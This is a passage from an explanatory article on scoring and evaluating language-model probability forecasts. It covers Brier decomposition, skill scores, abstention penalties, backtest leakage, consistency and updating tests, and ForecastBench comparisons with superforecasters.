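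An infinite penalty causes trouble of its own, since one mistaken 0% ruins a model's average however good its other forecasts are. Evaluators can limit the damage by capping the probabilities. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, move anything below one in a million up to that figure before computing the logarithmic score, and treat near-certainties the same way. The worst possible error then costs 13.8, about as much as twenty forecasts of 50%. (Whether a score has a limit also matters when developers use it as a reward in training.)

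### Splitting the Brier score into parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split a Brier score into parts that show what went wrong. A total score, such as 0.18, doesn't show this on its own.

Put all claims with the same stated probability into one group. Let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of the claims, with stated probability $p_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of the group that turned out true. The earlier algebra works with this observed frequency in place of the true chance, so the average score within the group is $(p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. If $\bar{o}$ is the share of all claims that turned out true, the average of $o_k(1-o_k)$ over the groups equals $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus the average squared distance of the $o_k$ from $\bar{o}$. Together these give

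$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{spread of outcomes}}$$

Discrimination is a squared distance here, unlike the percentage of correctly ordered pairs in earlier tables. The spread of outcomes depends only on the questions. The split can be applied to the three ways of answering ten claims that introduced the Brier score:

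| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Spread | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five claims, 40% on five | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% on five claims, 20% on five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The model that gave 80% and 40% separated true claims from false ones as well as the model that gave 80% and 20%. Its only error was the number it gave one group, which software could correct by converting 40% to 20%. This kind of correction can't help the model that always gave 50%, because it gave true and false claims the same number.

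Aggarwal split the score of the share-price forecasts that did worse than a constant 50% into calibration error, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes: $0.0391 - 0.0081 + 0.2500 = 0.2809$. Correcting the calibration would have lowered the score only to 0.242, just below the 0.25 that a constant 50% earns, because the forecasts contained very little information about the outcomes.

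Aggarwal used a newer version of the split that replaces the groups with a curve. The curve cannot fall as the stated probability rises, which matters here because the models tended to give higher probabilities to events that were less likely to happen. Murphy's formula would count even that as discrimination, since it measures only how much the groups' frequencies differ.

### The best score anyone can expect

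An honest forecast of an event with probability $q$ still has an average Brier score of $q(1-q)$, the lowest anyone can expect. This minimum is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. It is zero for knowledge questions, because somebody who has found the record can state the answer with certainty. A Brier score of 0.15 on questions about birthplaces therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement, while 0.21 on events that each have a 70% chance is the best average a forecaster can expect.

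The lowest expected penalty also depends on what the forecaster knows. With the coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, a forecaster who doesn't know which can do no better than answer 50%, for an expected penalty of 0.25. Knowing the bias reduces the penalty to 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is due to epistemic uncertainty, and the remaining 0.21 to aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody can calculate either figure for an election, so an evaluator can't tell exactly how far a forecaster was from the best possible score.

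A model without a search tool can't reach an average penalty of zero on knowledge questions either. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that an answer is already right or wrong once the model has given it, but a model with limited information can still be uncertain which. If the model honestly gives 20% to its guess about the Tartu birthplace, its penalty averages 0.16 because it lacks the record.

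Open questions have a floor of zero in principle too, but nobody can get near it for Europa with the evidence available in 2026.

On knowledge questions, a model can also get a perfect confidence score without answering anything correctly, because it chooses the answer it rates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model can have no calibration error if it answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence. Its Brier score would also be zero. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy alongside any confidence score. A forecaster who has to give the probability of a specified event can't get a perfect score this way.

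### Comparing with a base rate or a market price

Forecasters usually deal with the floor by comparing a score with that of a simple reference forecast on the same questions. The Brier skill score is

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a model that matches the reference and negative for one that does worse. The usual reference is the base rate, whose Brier score is the spread of outcomes. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) shows that skill against this reference equals discrimination minus calibration error, divided by the spread. For the model that gave forecasts of 80% and 40%, skill is $(0.09 - 0.02)/0.25 = 0.28$. For Aggarwal's share-price forecasts, it is −0.124.

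The baseline for judging a model's Brier score needs to be demanding. If only 10% of the events in a test happen, always saying 10% scores 0.09 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A model that scores 0.12 beats the constant 50% forecast but does worse than someone who knew only the base rate.

Even with a good reference, skill depends on how much the events' probabilities vary as well as on forecasting quality. If every event in a test has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% each time, which matches the base rate, and gets a skill of zero. If half the events have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, forecasting the base rate of 50% every time scores 0.25 and a perfect forecaster scores 0.09, for a skill of 0.64.

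Using the test's own base rate also assumes knowledge that nobody had beforehand. Forecasters could use only past frequencies, and they would have had to choose which past cases to count. The singer may have cancelled one concert in twenty, but singers with the same illness may cancel half of theirs. The first rate would be much easier for a model to beat than the second.

Dividing by the reference forecast's score creates a subtler problem, and *Forecasting* classes the skill score as improper. Suppose the reference forecast is 20% and a forecaster believes the chance is 50%. The reference scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. If an evaluator divides by the reference's score on each question, errors count sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 6%. Dividing the totals for a large set of questions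 makes this distortion small. Subtracting the reference's score avoids it because, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome doesn't change which report is best.

A market price is often a better reference than a base rate because it can reflect news about the particular event. Levy uses prices from the prediction market Polymarket as the best available approximation to the true chances. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, also relies on market prices for some questions. Using prices this way assumes that the market is efficient, meaning that prices already reflect the available information. This is more plausible for a market with thousands of traders than for one with ten. The price must also come from the time of the forecast, since a later one may reflect news that the model couldn't have had.

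Tiwari and colleagues compared four open-weight models with existing forecasts from markets, groups of forecasters and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions. After a correction for calibration, the existing forecasts had a Brier score of 0.076. The best model's score was 25% higher (worse), at about 0.095, which gives it a skill of −0.25 relative to those forecasts. Its score was still much better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give.

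A model with a negative skill score can still be useful. When Tiwari and colleagues combined the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, the combination scored 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone. The models' errors were larger than those of the existing forecasts, but partly different. Showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved the improvement, perhaps because they moved towards it. A model that only repeats the market price gets a skill score of zero but doesn't improve the combination.

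### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a model states 80% for each of 200 claims, half of them facts and half predictions.

| Claims | Stated | Turned out true | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 facts | 80% | 70 | 10 points too high | 0.22 |
| 100 events | 80% | 90 | 10 points too low | 0.10 |
| All 200 | 80% | 160 | None | 0.16 |

The pooled calibration is perfect, but the model is overconfident about facts and underconfident about events. Correcting its probabilities using the pooled results would leave them unchanged. Its apparent calibration also depends on the mix of facts and events. With 150 facts and 50 events, and the same share of true claims in each group, 75% of all the claims would be true and the model would look overconfident.

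The error raises the pooled Brier score slightly. A model that said 70% for the facts and 90% for the events would score 0.15 instead of 0.16. But Murphy's split would attribute the 0.01 difference to poor discrimination, so an evaluator who saw only the pooled figures would look for the wrong fault.

Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose a model assigns 95% to each of 100 easy facts, of which 95 are true, and 55% to each of 100 events, of which 55 happen. Within each group, the probabilities are all the same and don't separate true claims from false ones, so the model ranks a true claim above a false one 50% of the time, counting ties as half. Across all 200 claims, the figure rises to 77%, only because the model is more confident about facts than about events.

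Errors cancelled out in Aggarwal's share-price forecasts. The average stated probability was 49.1%, and 50.6% of the events happened, so comparing the averages would show an error of only 1.5 points. But the expected calibration error was 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten. Five equal bins put all forecasts from 40% to 60% together, so those that were too high probably cancelled others that were too low.

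Evaluators should therefore report accuracy, calibration and the Brier score separately for knowledge questions, future questions, and open questions that have since been resolved. They should also separate forecasts by the time left until resolution. A forecast made the day before an election can use final polls, so a model tested mostly on such forecasts will score better than an equally skilled model tested a year ahead.

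Scoring questions as soon as they resolve can also bias the sample. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening by the end of December, and are equally likely to happen in any month of the year. By the end of June, about 15 will have happened and their questions will have resolved as "yes", but none of the other questions can resolve as "no" until the year ends. An evaluator who scored only the resolved questions in July would find that forecasts of 30% came true every time. Evaluators can avoid this bias by waiting until every question with the same deadline has resolved.

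Separate reports require more questions. If a model gives 100 unrelated claims an 80% probability, chance alone typically moves the share that turn out true by about 4 points, so a 10-point gap from 80% is fairly good evidence of miscalibration. With 25 claims, chance typically moves the share by about 8 points, and the same gap could easily be luck.

### Scores that allow "I don't know"

The Brier score cannot be calculated for a model that gives no probability. Most benchmarks of factual knowledge count only right answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, and guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined worked this way, and the tenth gave at most limited credit for "I don't know".

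They propose telling the model the price of an error in advance, an idea already set out in the paper's earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. For a model that is right with probability $c$, answering earns on average

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

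This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. The penalty for an error is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 version mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) Giving a fraction $t$ of full marks for declining to answer, and zero for an error, creates the same incentive.

Penalties can change rankings a lot. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, without mentioning any penalty. The table also shows the scores the models' answers would have earned with penalties.

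| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 | −0.46 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its replies were wrong. GPT-5-mini scored lower only because it declined to answer more often. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini.

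The same rule works badly for forecasts. Suppose a model gives the concert a 60% chance of cancellation, and its forecasts of 60% come true 60% of the time. With $t = 0.75$, predicting a cancellation earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average, so the model should decline to answer. But the 60% forecast would have led the concertgoer to buy the refundable ticket, saving €30 on average. On yes-or-no questions, this threshold rules out every forecast between 25% and 75%. In an election with many candidates, it would rule out a 40% forecast for the favourite.

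The rule also ignores differences in confidence above the threshold, since a right answer earns 1 point whether the model is 76% or 99% confident. Kalai and colleagues designed it for factual questions and describe its three categories (right, wrong and declined) as deliberately simple. It suits the question about the Tartu birthplace better than the one about the concert.

For questions about the future, an evaluator can score the stated probability and treat "I don't know" as a forecast of the base rate, or of 50% where no base rate is available. The average penalty for declining is then $q(1-q) + (b-q)^2$, where $q$ is the event's true chance and $b$ is the base rate, so a forecaster who knows $q$ never scores better by declining. A model that knows nothing beyond the base rate gets the same score whether it states the base rate or says "I don't know".

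### Comparing models with strategies that need no knowledge

Any score for uncertainty should appear beside the scores of two trivial strategies, always saying 50% and always declining to answer. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a model's judgement contributed anything. Comparison with a constant 50% showed the weakness of the share-price forecasts.

A model that always declines scores zero under the penalty rule, and models that try to answer can score lower. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, stating in each prompt how much credit declining would earn. The models declined more often as that credit rose, but not often enough. All four scored between 0.14 and 0.46 at the equivalent of a penalty of 1, but below zero at the equivalents of penalties of 3 and 9.

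A model that declines every question can also score well on a poorly balanced test. Before training his small model, Aggarwal set a target of 42 on a measure of truthfulness. He later found that declining every question scored 50 on a test with 216 unpredictable questions and 72 answerable ones. A better measure for such tests is the share of unpredictable questions a model declines minus the share of answerable ones it declines. Models that always decline and models that never decline both score zero.

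## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

Nobody can calculate the Brier score of a forecast about the French election until next spring, and by then newer models may have replaced the one that made it. Before then, evaluators can test the model on past events that weren't in its training data, check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other, examine how it revises them, or compare them with other forecasters' predictions.

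### Backtests and leaked answers

A backtest asks a model to forecast events that have already happened but fall after its training cutoff. For example, a model whose training data end in December 2025 can forecast Hungary's April 2026 election, and the evaluator can score the forecast immediately. If the model has no information about the result, the score is as informative as one from a live test. But answers can leak to the model, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through training data from leaks through material the model retrieves during the test.

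A model's training data may include material from after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, it answered that it had no information about such a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. This may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, since developers rarely change a version's weights after releasing it.

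A search tool also leaks later information, even when the evaluator restricts it by date. The Japanese atomic-bomb survivors' group Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the group's name, limited to pages dated January to September 2024, one result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize. Publishers can update a page, or the sidebar next to an article, without changing the page's date.

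The ranking of old pages in search results can also hint at later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The search engine had ranked the old pages using newer information about what was relevant.

The choice of questions in a backtest can also reveal their answers. In 2021 somebody could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already "no". A model could infer this from the date of the test, without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% of those in another had answers that could be inferred in this way.

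A related fault of questions written from news reports is that their wording can reveal the answer. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Few people would think of asking that unless it had happened. The dataset also included altered versions of its questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

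### Defences against leakage

Evaluators can avoid the Queen Elizabeth problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date. To prevent leaks through search, they can replace the live web with a frozen archive. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 18.8 million news articles with 1,568 resolved events from Polymarket. A model forecasting an event as of 1 April can search only articles dated 1 April or earlier. Outcomes can still leak if an article is misdated or if the model learned them in training.

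According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore information from after a given date is unreliable because models can't consistently judge which parts of their knowledge to exclude. The paper proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, dating each one, and basing the forecast only on claims that pass this date check.

A model has more information about the state of the world near its training cutoff, so its forecasts get worse for later events even if nothing has leaked. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this can cause a false alarm, because many evaluators compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff and suspect memorization if it did better on the earlier ones. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, and four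 of the five still did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the earlier questions. They also prove that backtest scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the evaluator adds.

Even a partial leak of the outcome can badly distort a forecast's score. Suppose a model would have given an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happened. Its Brier penalty would have been 0.36. If a vague memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

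Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. Performance based on general knowledge should decline gradually over time, while memorized outcomes stop at the training cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there indicates leakage. Alternatively, an evaluator can find a similar model whose training data don't cover the test period and subtract its change in performance from that of the suspect model. Both methods worked on models in which the researchers had deliberately planted leaks. Among leading commercial models, the researchers found a sign of leakage at the cutoff in one, and none in five others that a simple before-and-after comparison would have made look suspicious. The methods could still have missed a small leak.

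### Forecasts that contradict one another

Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such rules to test models when nobody can check whether their answers are correct. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A violation proves that at least one forecast is wrong but doesn't show which.

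Treating forecasts as betting prices lets us measure these contradictions on a common scale. For example, a model might give a new railway tunnel a 40% chance of opening by June and a 30% chance of opening by December. It would then buy or sell a ticket that pays €100 if the tunnel opens by June for €40, and a ticket that pays €100 if it opens by December for €30. A bettor could sell the model a June ticket and buy a December ticket from it at those prices.

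| Tunnel opens | Bettor's result on the June ticket | Bettor's result on the December ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | −€60 | +€70 | +€10 |
| July to December | +€40 | +€70 | +€110 |
| Later or never | +€40 | −€30 | +€10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which the model loses money whatever happens. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. De Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against them.

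*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models against ten consistency rules. One was the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100%. A set of forecasts counted as a violation if someone betting at the model's odds could guarantee at least as much profit as if the model had given 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule in 58% of cases and gave clearly different answers to two wordings of the same question in 56%. It did better when one event implied another, as winning the World Cup implies surviving the group stage, and committed violations in 27% of those cases.

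The researchers then compared the size of each model's violations with its Brier score on questions that had resolved. Violations of a conditional probability rule were the best predictor. Under this rule, the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens must equal the chance that both happen. The correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Violations of the negation rule were much less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

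These correlations come from a small group of models, and they partly reflect that better models do better at most things. Making forecasts coherent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts followed the chosen rules better, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. A model that always answers 50% passes several of the checks, including the negation rule, and a model that is certain of one absurd future passes all of them.

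Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar link in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models about the next day's movement of share prices, with each question in a separate session. Models with more coherent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores (rank correlation 0.91). The guaranteed profit per euro staked ranged from about 0.2 cents to 20 cents, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A coherence test may therefore separate models clearly even when their accuracy is almost the same. Some models could have seen the share prices in training, which may have affected their Brier scores.

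The number of contradictions depends heavily on how an evaluator asks the questions. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 related events in one prompt nearly eliminated contradictions, presumably because the model could make its answers consistent. Adding an irrelevant note, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, greatly increased them. If the same note accompanies a question and its opposite, it may pull both answers towards 70%. Asking the questions in separate sessions is a harder and more realistic test, since different users ask related questions without seeing one another's answers.

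### How much a forecast should move

A consistent forecast already equals the average of its expected later values, so the next revision should not, on average, move it up or down. If a model's forecast is 50% and its expected value next week is 60%, the forecast should already be 60%. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The property determines how much forecasts should move on average. Write $p_t$ for the forecast at time $t$. Each squared change is equal to

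$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 = p_{t+1}^2 - p_t^2 - 2p_t\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

The last term averages zero, because the expected change is zero. Adding up the other terms from the first forecast $p_0$ to the final one $p_T$ cancels everything in between. At the end the forecaster knows the outcome, so $p_T$ is 0 or 1. It therefore equals its own square, and its average is $p_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 = \mathbb{E}[p_T^2]-p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

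For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average. In the singer example, the medical report moves the forecast from 50% to either 20% or 80%, which adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$. From 80%, the final step adds 0.04 if the singer cancels and 0.64 if not, for an average of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. The average is the same from 20%, so the total is 0.25.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test of forecasts that works even before the outcome is known. Over any period, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast $p$ should equal, on average, the fall in its uncertainty, measured by $p(1-p)$. A model that swings between 40% and 60% every week for ten weeks accumulates $10 \times 0.2^2 = 0.40$ of movement but ends no more certain than it began, so it is probably overreacting to each week's news.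 A model that becomes very confident through many small steps in the same direction moves too little, which suggests that it was slow to update on the evidence.

One sequence of forecasts rarely proves anything, since honest forecasters sometimes have a run of surprises. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% could easily accumulate 0.40 of movement, and Augenblick and Rabin's proof rules out only totals above 2.69 with 95% confidence. Smaller faults become visible over many sequences. In a panel of more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, forecasts moved 20% more than they should have.

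Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that prices of stock-market options moved too much long before the options expired and too little in roughly the last ten days. The test can also miss bad forecasts. A model that forecasts 50% until the result is announced always passes, with movement of exactly 0.25, even if it ignored excellent evidence.

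### Tests of revision in language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, with results that seem to conflict. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) treated each step of a model's written reasoning as a revision and used another model to estimate the probability expressed at that step. It then tested whether the current probability predicted the direction of the next change, which it shouldn't. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the next change tended to be more upward when the current probability was higher. On forecasting questions, a probability 50 points higher was typically followed by a change about 2 points more upward at each step. Set-ups with more predictable revisions also had worse Brier scores.

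*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite fault. Five models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and received the results after each batch. Their stated beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, and the gap was largest after the first results. Both findings may be right, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning on their own, while Akke and colleagues studied models receiving new data. A model could revise its first estimate too little while reasoning and still revise it too much when new data arrive.

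Akke and colleagues also point out that random variation makes even a rational forecaster appear to overreact. If a model's answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, each revision adds $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ of false movement. Twenty revisions add 0.10, a large error when the expected total is 0.25. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. The same noise would have pushed He and colleagues' results towards overreaction, so it doesn't explain the entrenchment they found. Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging several runs at each date.

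Neither study tracked a model's forecasts of one event over weeks of real news. Forecast-Dojo could supply such data, because models forecast each of its test events on at least three successive dates.

### Comparison with other forecasters

An evaluator can also compare an unresolved forecast with a market price. If the price equaled the true probability of the event, the squared difference between the forecast and the price would rank models by their expected Brier scores before the outcome was known. But errors in the price can distort the ranking, and the comparison would penalize a model for a more accurate forecast based on information the traders lack.

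Comparing a model's forecasts with market prices is also easy to game. Paleka and colleagues note in their paper on evaluation pitfalls that a model with a search tool can look up the market price and repeat it, matching it perfectly without any forecasting. They suggest giving every model the price and measuring how much its forecast improves on that price. This tests skill better, but it requires knowing the outcome.

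Many questions have no market, and a market on an event a century away would give traders little reason to be accurate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, instead score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them. In an experiment on resolvable questions, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

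Reciprocal scoring is one of a group of methods, often called peer prediction, that reward people for how well their reports predict other people's. They can save time as well as substitute for missing outcomes. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 resolved questions to distinguish accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and suggests that comparing forecasters with each other could identify the accurate ones sooner.

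The main objection to such methods is that they reward agreement even when the group is wrong. Suppose a forecaster learns privately that the singer has recovered and puts the chance of cancellation at 10%, but expects everyone else to say 40%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the others' average, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and none for reporting 40%. Karger and colleagues' experiment shows that people can be accurate under this incentive, but they still have a reason to withhold private information.

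Judging forecasts by how closely they agree is probably riskier with language models, which learn from much of the same text. Aggarwal's models mostly agreed with one another on share prices, so this method would have rated them highly, yet they did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

### Questions that may never resolve

For distant events, coherence is the easiest property to check. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks for questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about share-price movements two, five and ten years ahead and found roughly three to four times as much incoherence as for the next day. This shows that the model's long-range probabilities were inconsistent with one another, but not whether they were too high or too low.

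Comparing a long-range estimate with those of other forecasters can at least show whether it makes sense to other informed people. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' estimates, for risks such as human extinction, where a forecast is useful only before the outcome is known. But if all the forecasters overlook the same thing, comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

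Evaluators can check whether a model's forecasts about open scientific problems are consistent, even though they can't yet check whether the forecasts are accurate. For example, a model that gives life on Europa a 10% chance must give life anywhere beyond Earth at least 10%. In mathematics, strict coherence requires a probability of 100% for every theorem, because theorems follow from the axioms. A mathematician who gave the Riemann hypothesis 95% in 2025 was therefore strictly incoherent, but nobody could have built a sure bet against that forecast without first settling the hypothesis. Useful checks therefore have to rely on logical relations that people already know.

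Conditional questions can fail to resolve even when their date arrives. An evaluator can score the forecast "If the Democrats win the election, there is a 20% chance of a stock-market crash" only if the Democrats win, but can check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts whether or not they win. If the model also gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning, then to be consistent it must give a 10% chance to a Democratic victory followed by a crash. The same conditional rule best predicted accuracy in 2024.

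Even a scored conditional forecast may not answer the question a user cares about. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a bad economy that helps the Democrats win and then continues after the election. "If the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" would be a good forecast, even though their victory wouldn't have caused the bad economy. A forecaster could try to fix this by forecasting every combination of the relevant circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a model. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works.

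History can't be rerun to test such forecasts, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, uses *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game and play on from it many times, with and without a change to one decision. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The game lets it compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts in the same game world.

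Replays also remove a limitation of ordinary scoring, where each event happens only once. Suppose a model gives a player a 70% chance of losing a war after breaking a treaty, and the player loses in 60 of 100 replays. The forecast was about 10 points too high, which a single war could not have shown. With 100 replays, chance alone typically moves the observed share of losses by about 5 points, so detecting smaller errors requires more replays. Real politics is harder to forecast than *Freeciv*, so the absolute scores won't carry over. Alexander hopes the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting is similar in both, but nobody has shown this yet.

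## How well models forecast, and how calibrated they are

In 2025 the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than language models, but by late 2026 the best systems built on those models were about as accurate as people. These results are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether a user can take a single "80%" at face value. They also don't show how much of the systems' accuracy came from market prices they could see.

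### The record up to 2025

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news and combined several forecasts. It was nearly as accurate as the average forecast on forecasting websites. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, the study could have detected only a large difference.

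ForecastBench sets a higher standard because it also compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from statistical series. An example is whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

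In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.131. The public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

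GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. The superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the model. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores for question difficulty and linked the two sets through other models that had taken part in between.

### ForecastBench in July 2026

Models caught up with superforecasters a few months earlier than the straight-line projection suggested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the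 time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

A high p-value is weak evidence that two forecasters are equal, because p-values around 0.15 would also be common if the superforecasters were slightly better. The institute says its results fit parity better than superiority and may change as more questions resolve.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent articles, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot will get a less accurate forecast. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

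Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have had two more years to improve. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and update often. The company adds that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions because a sports database can resolve them.

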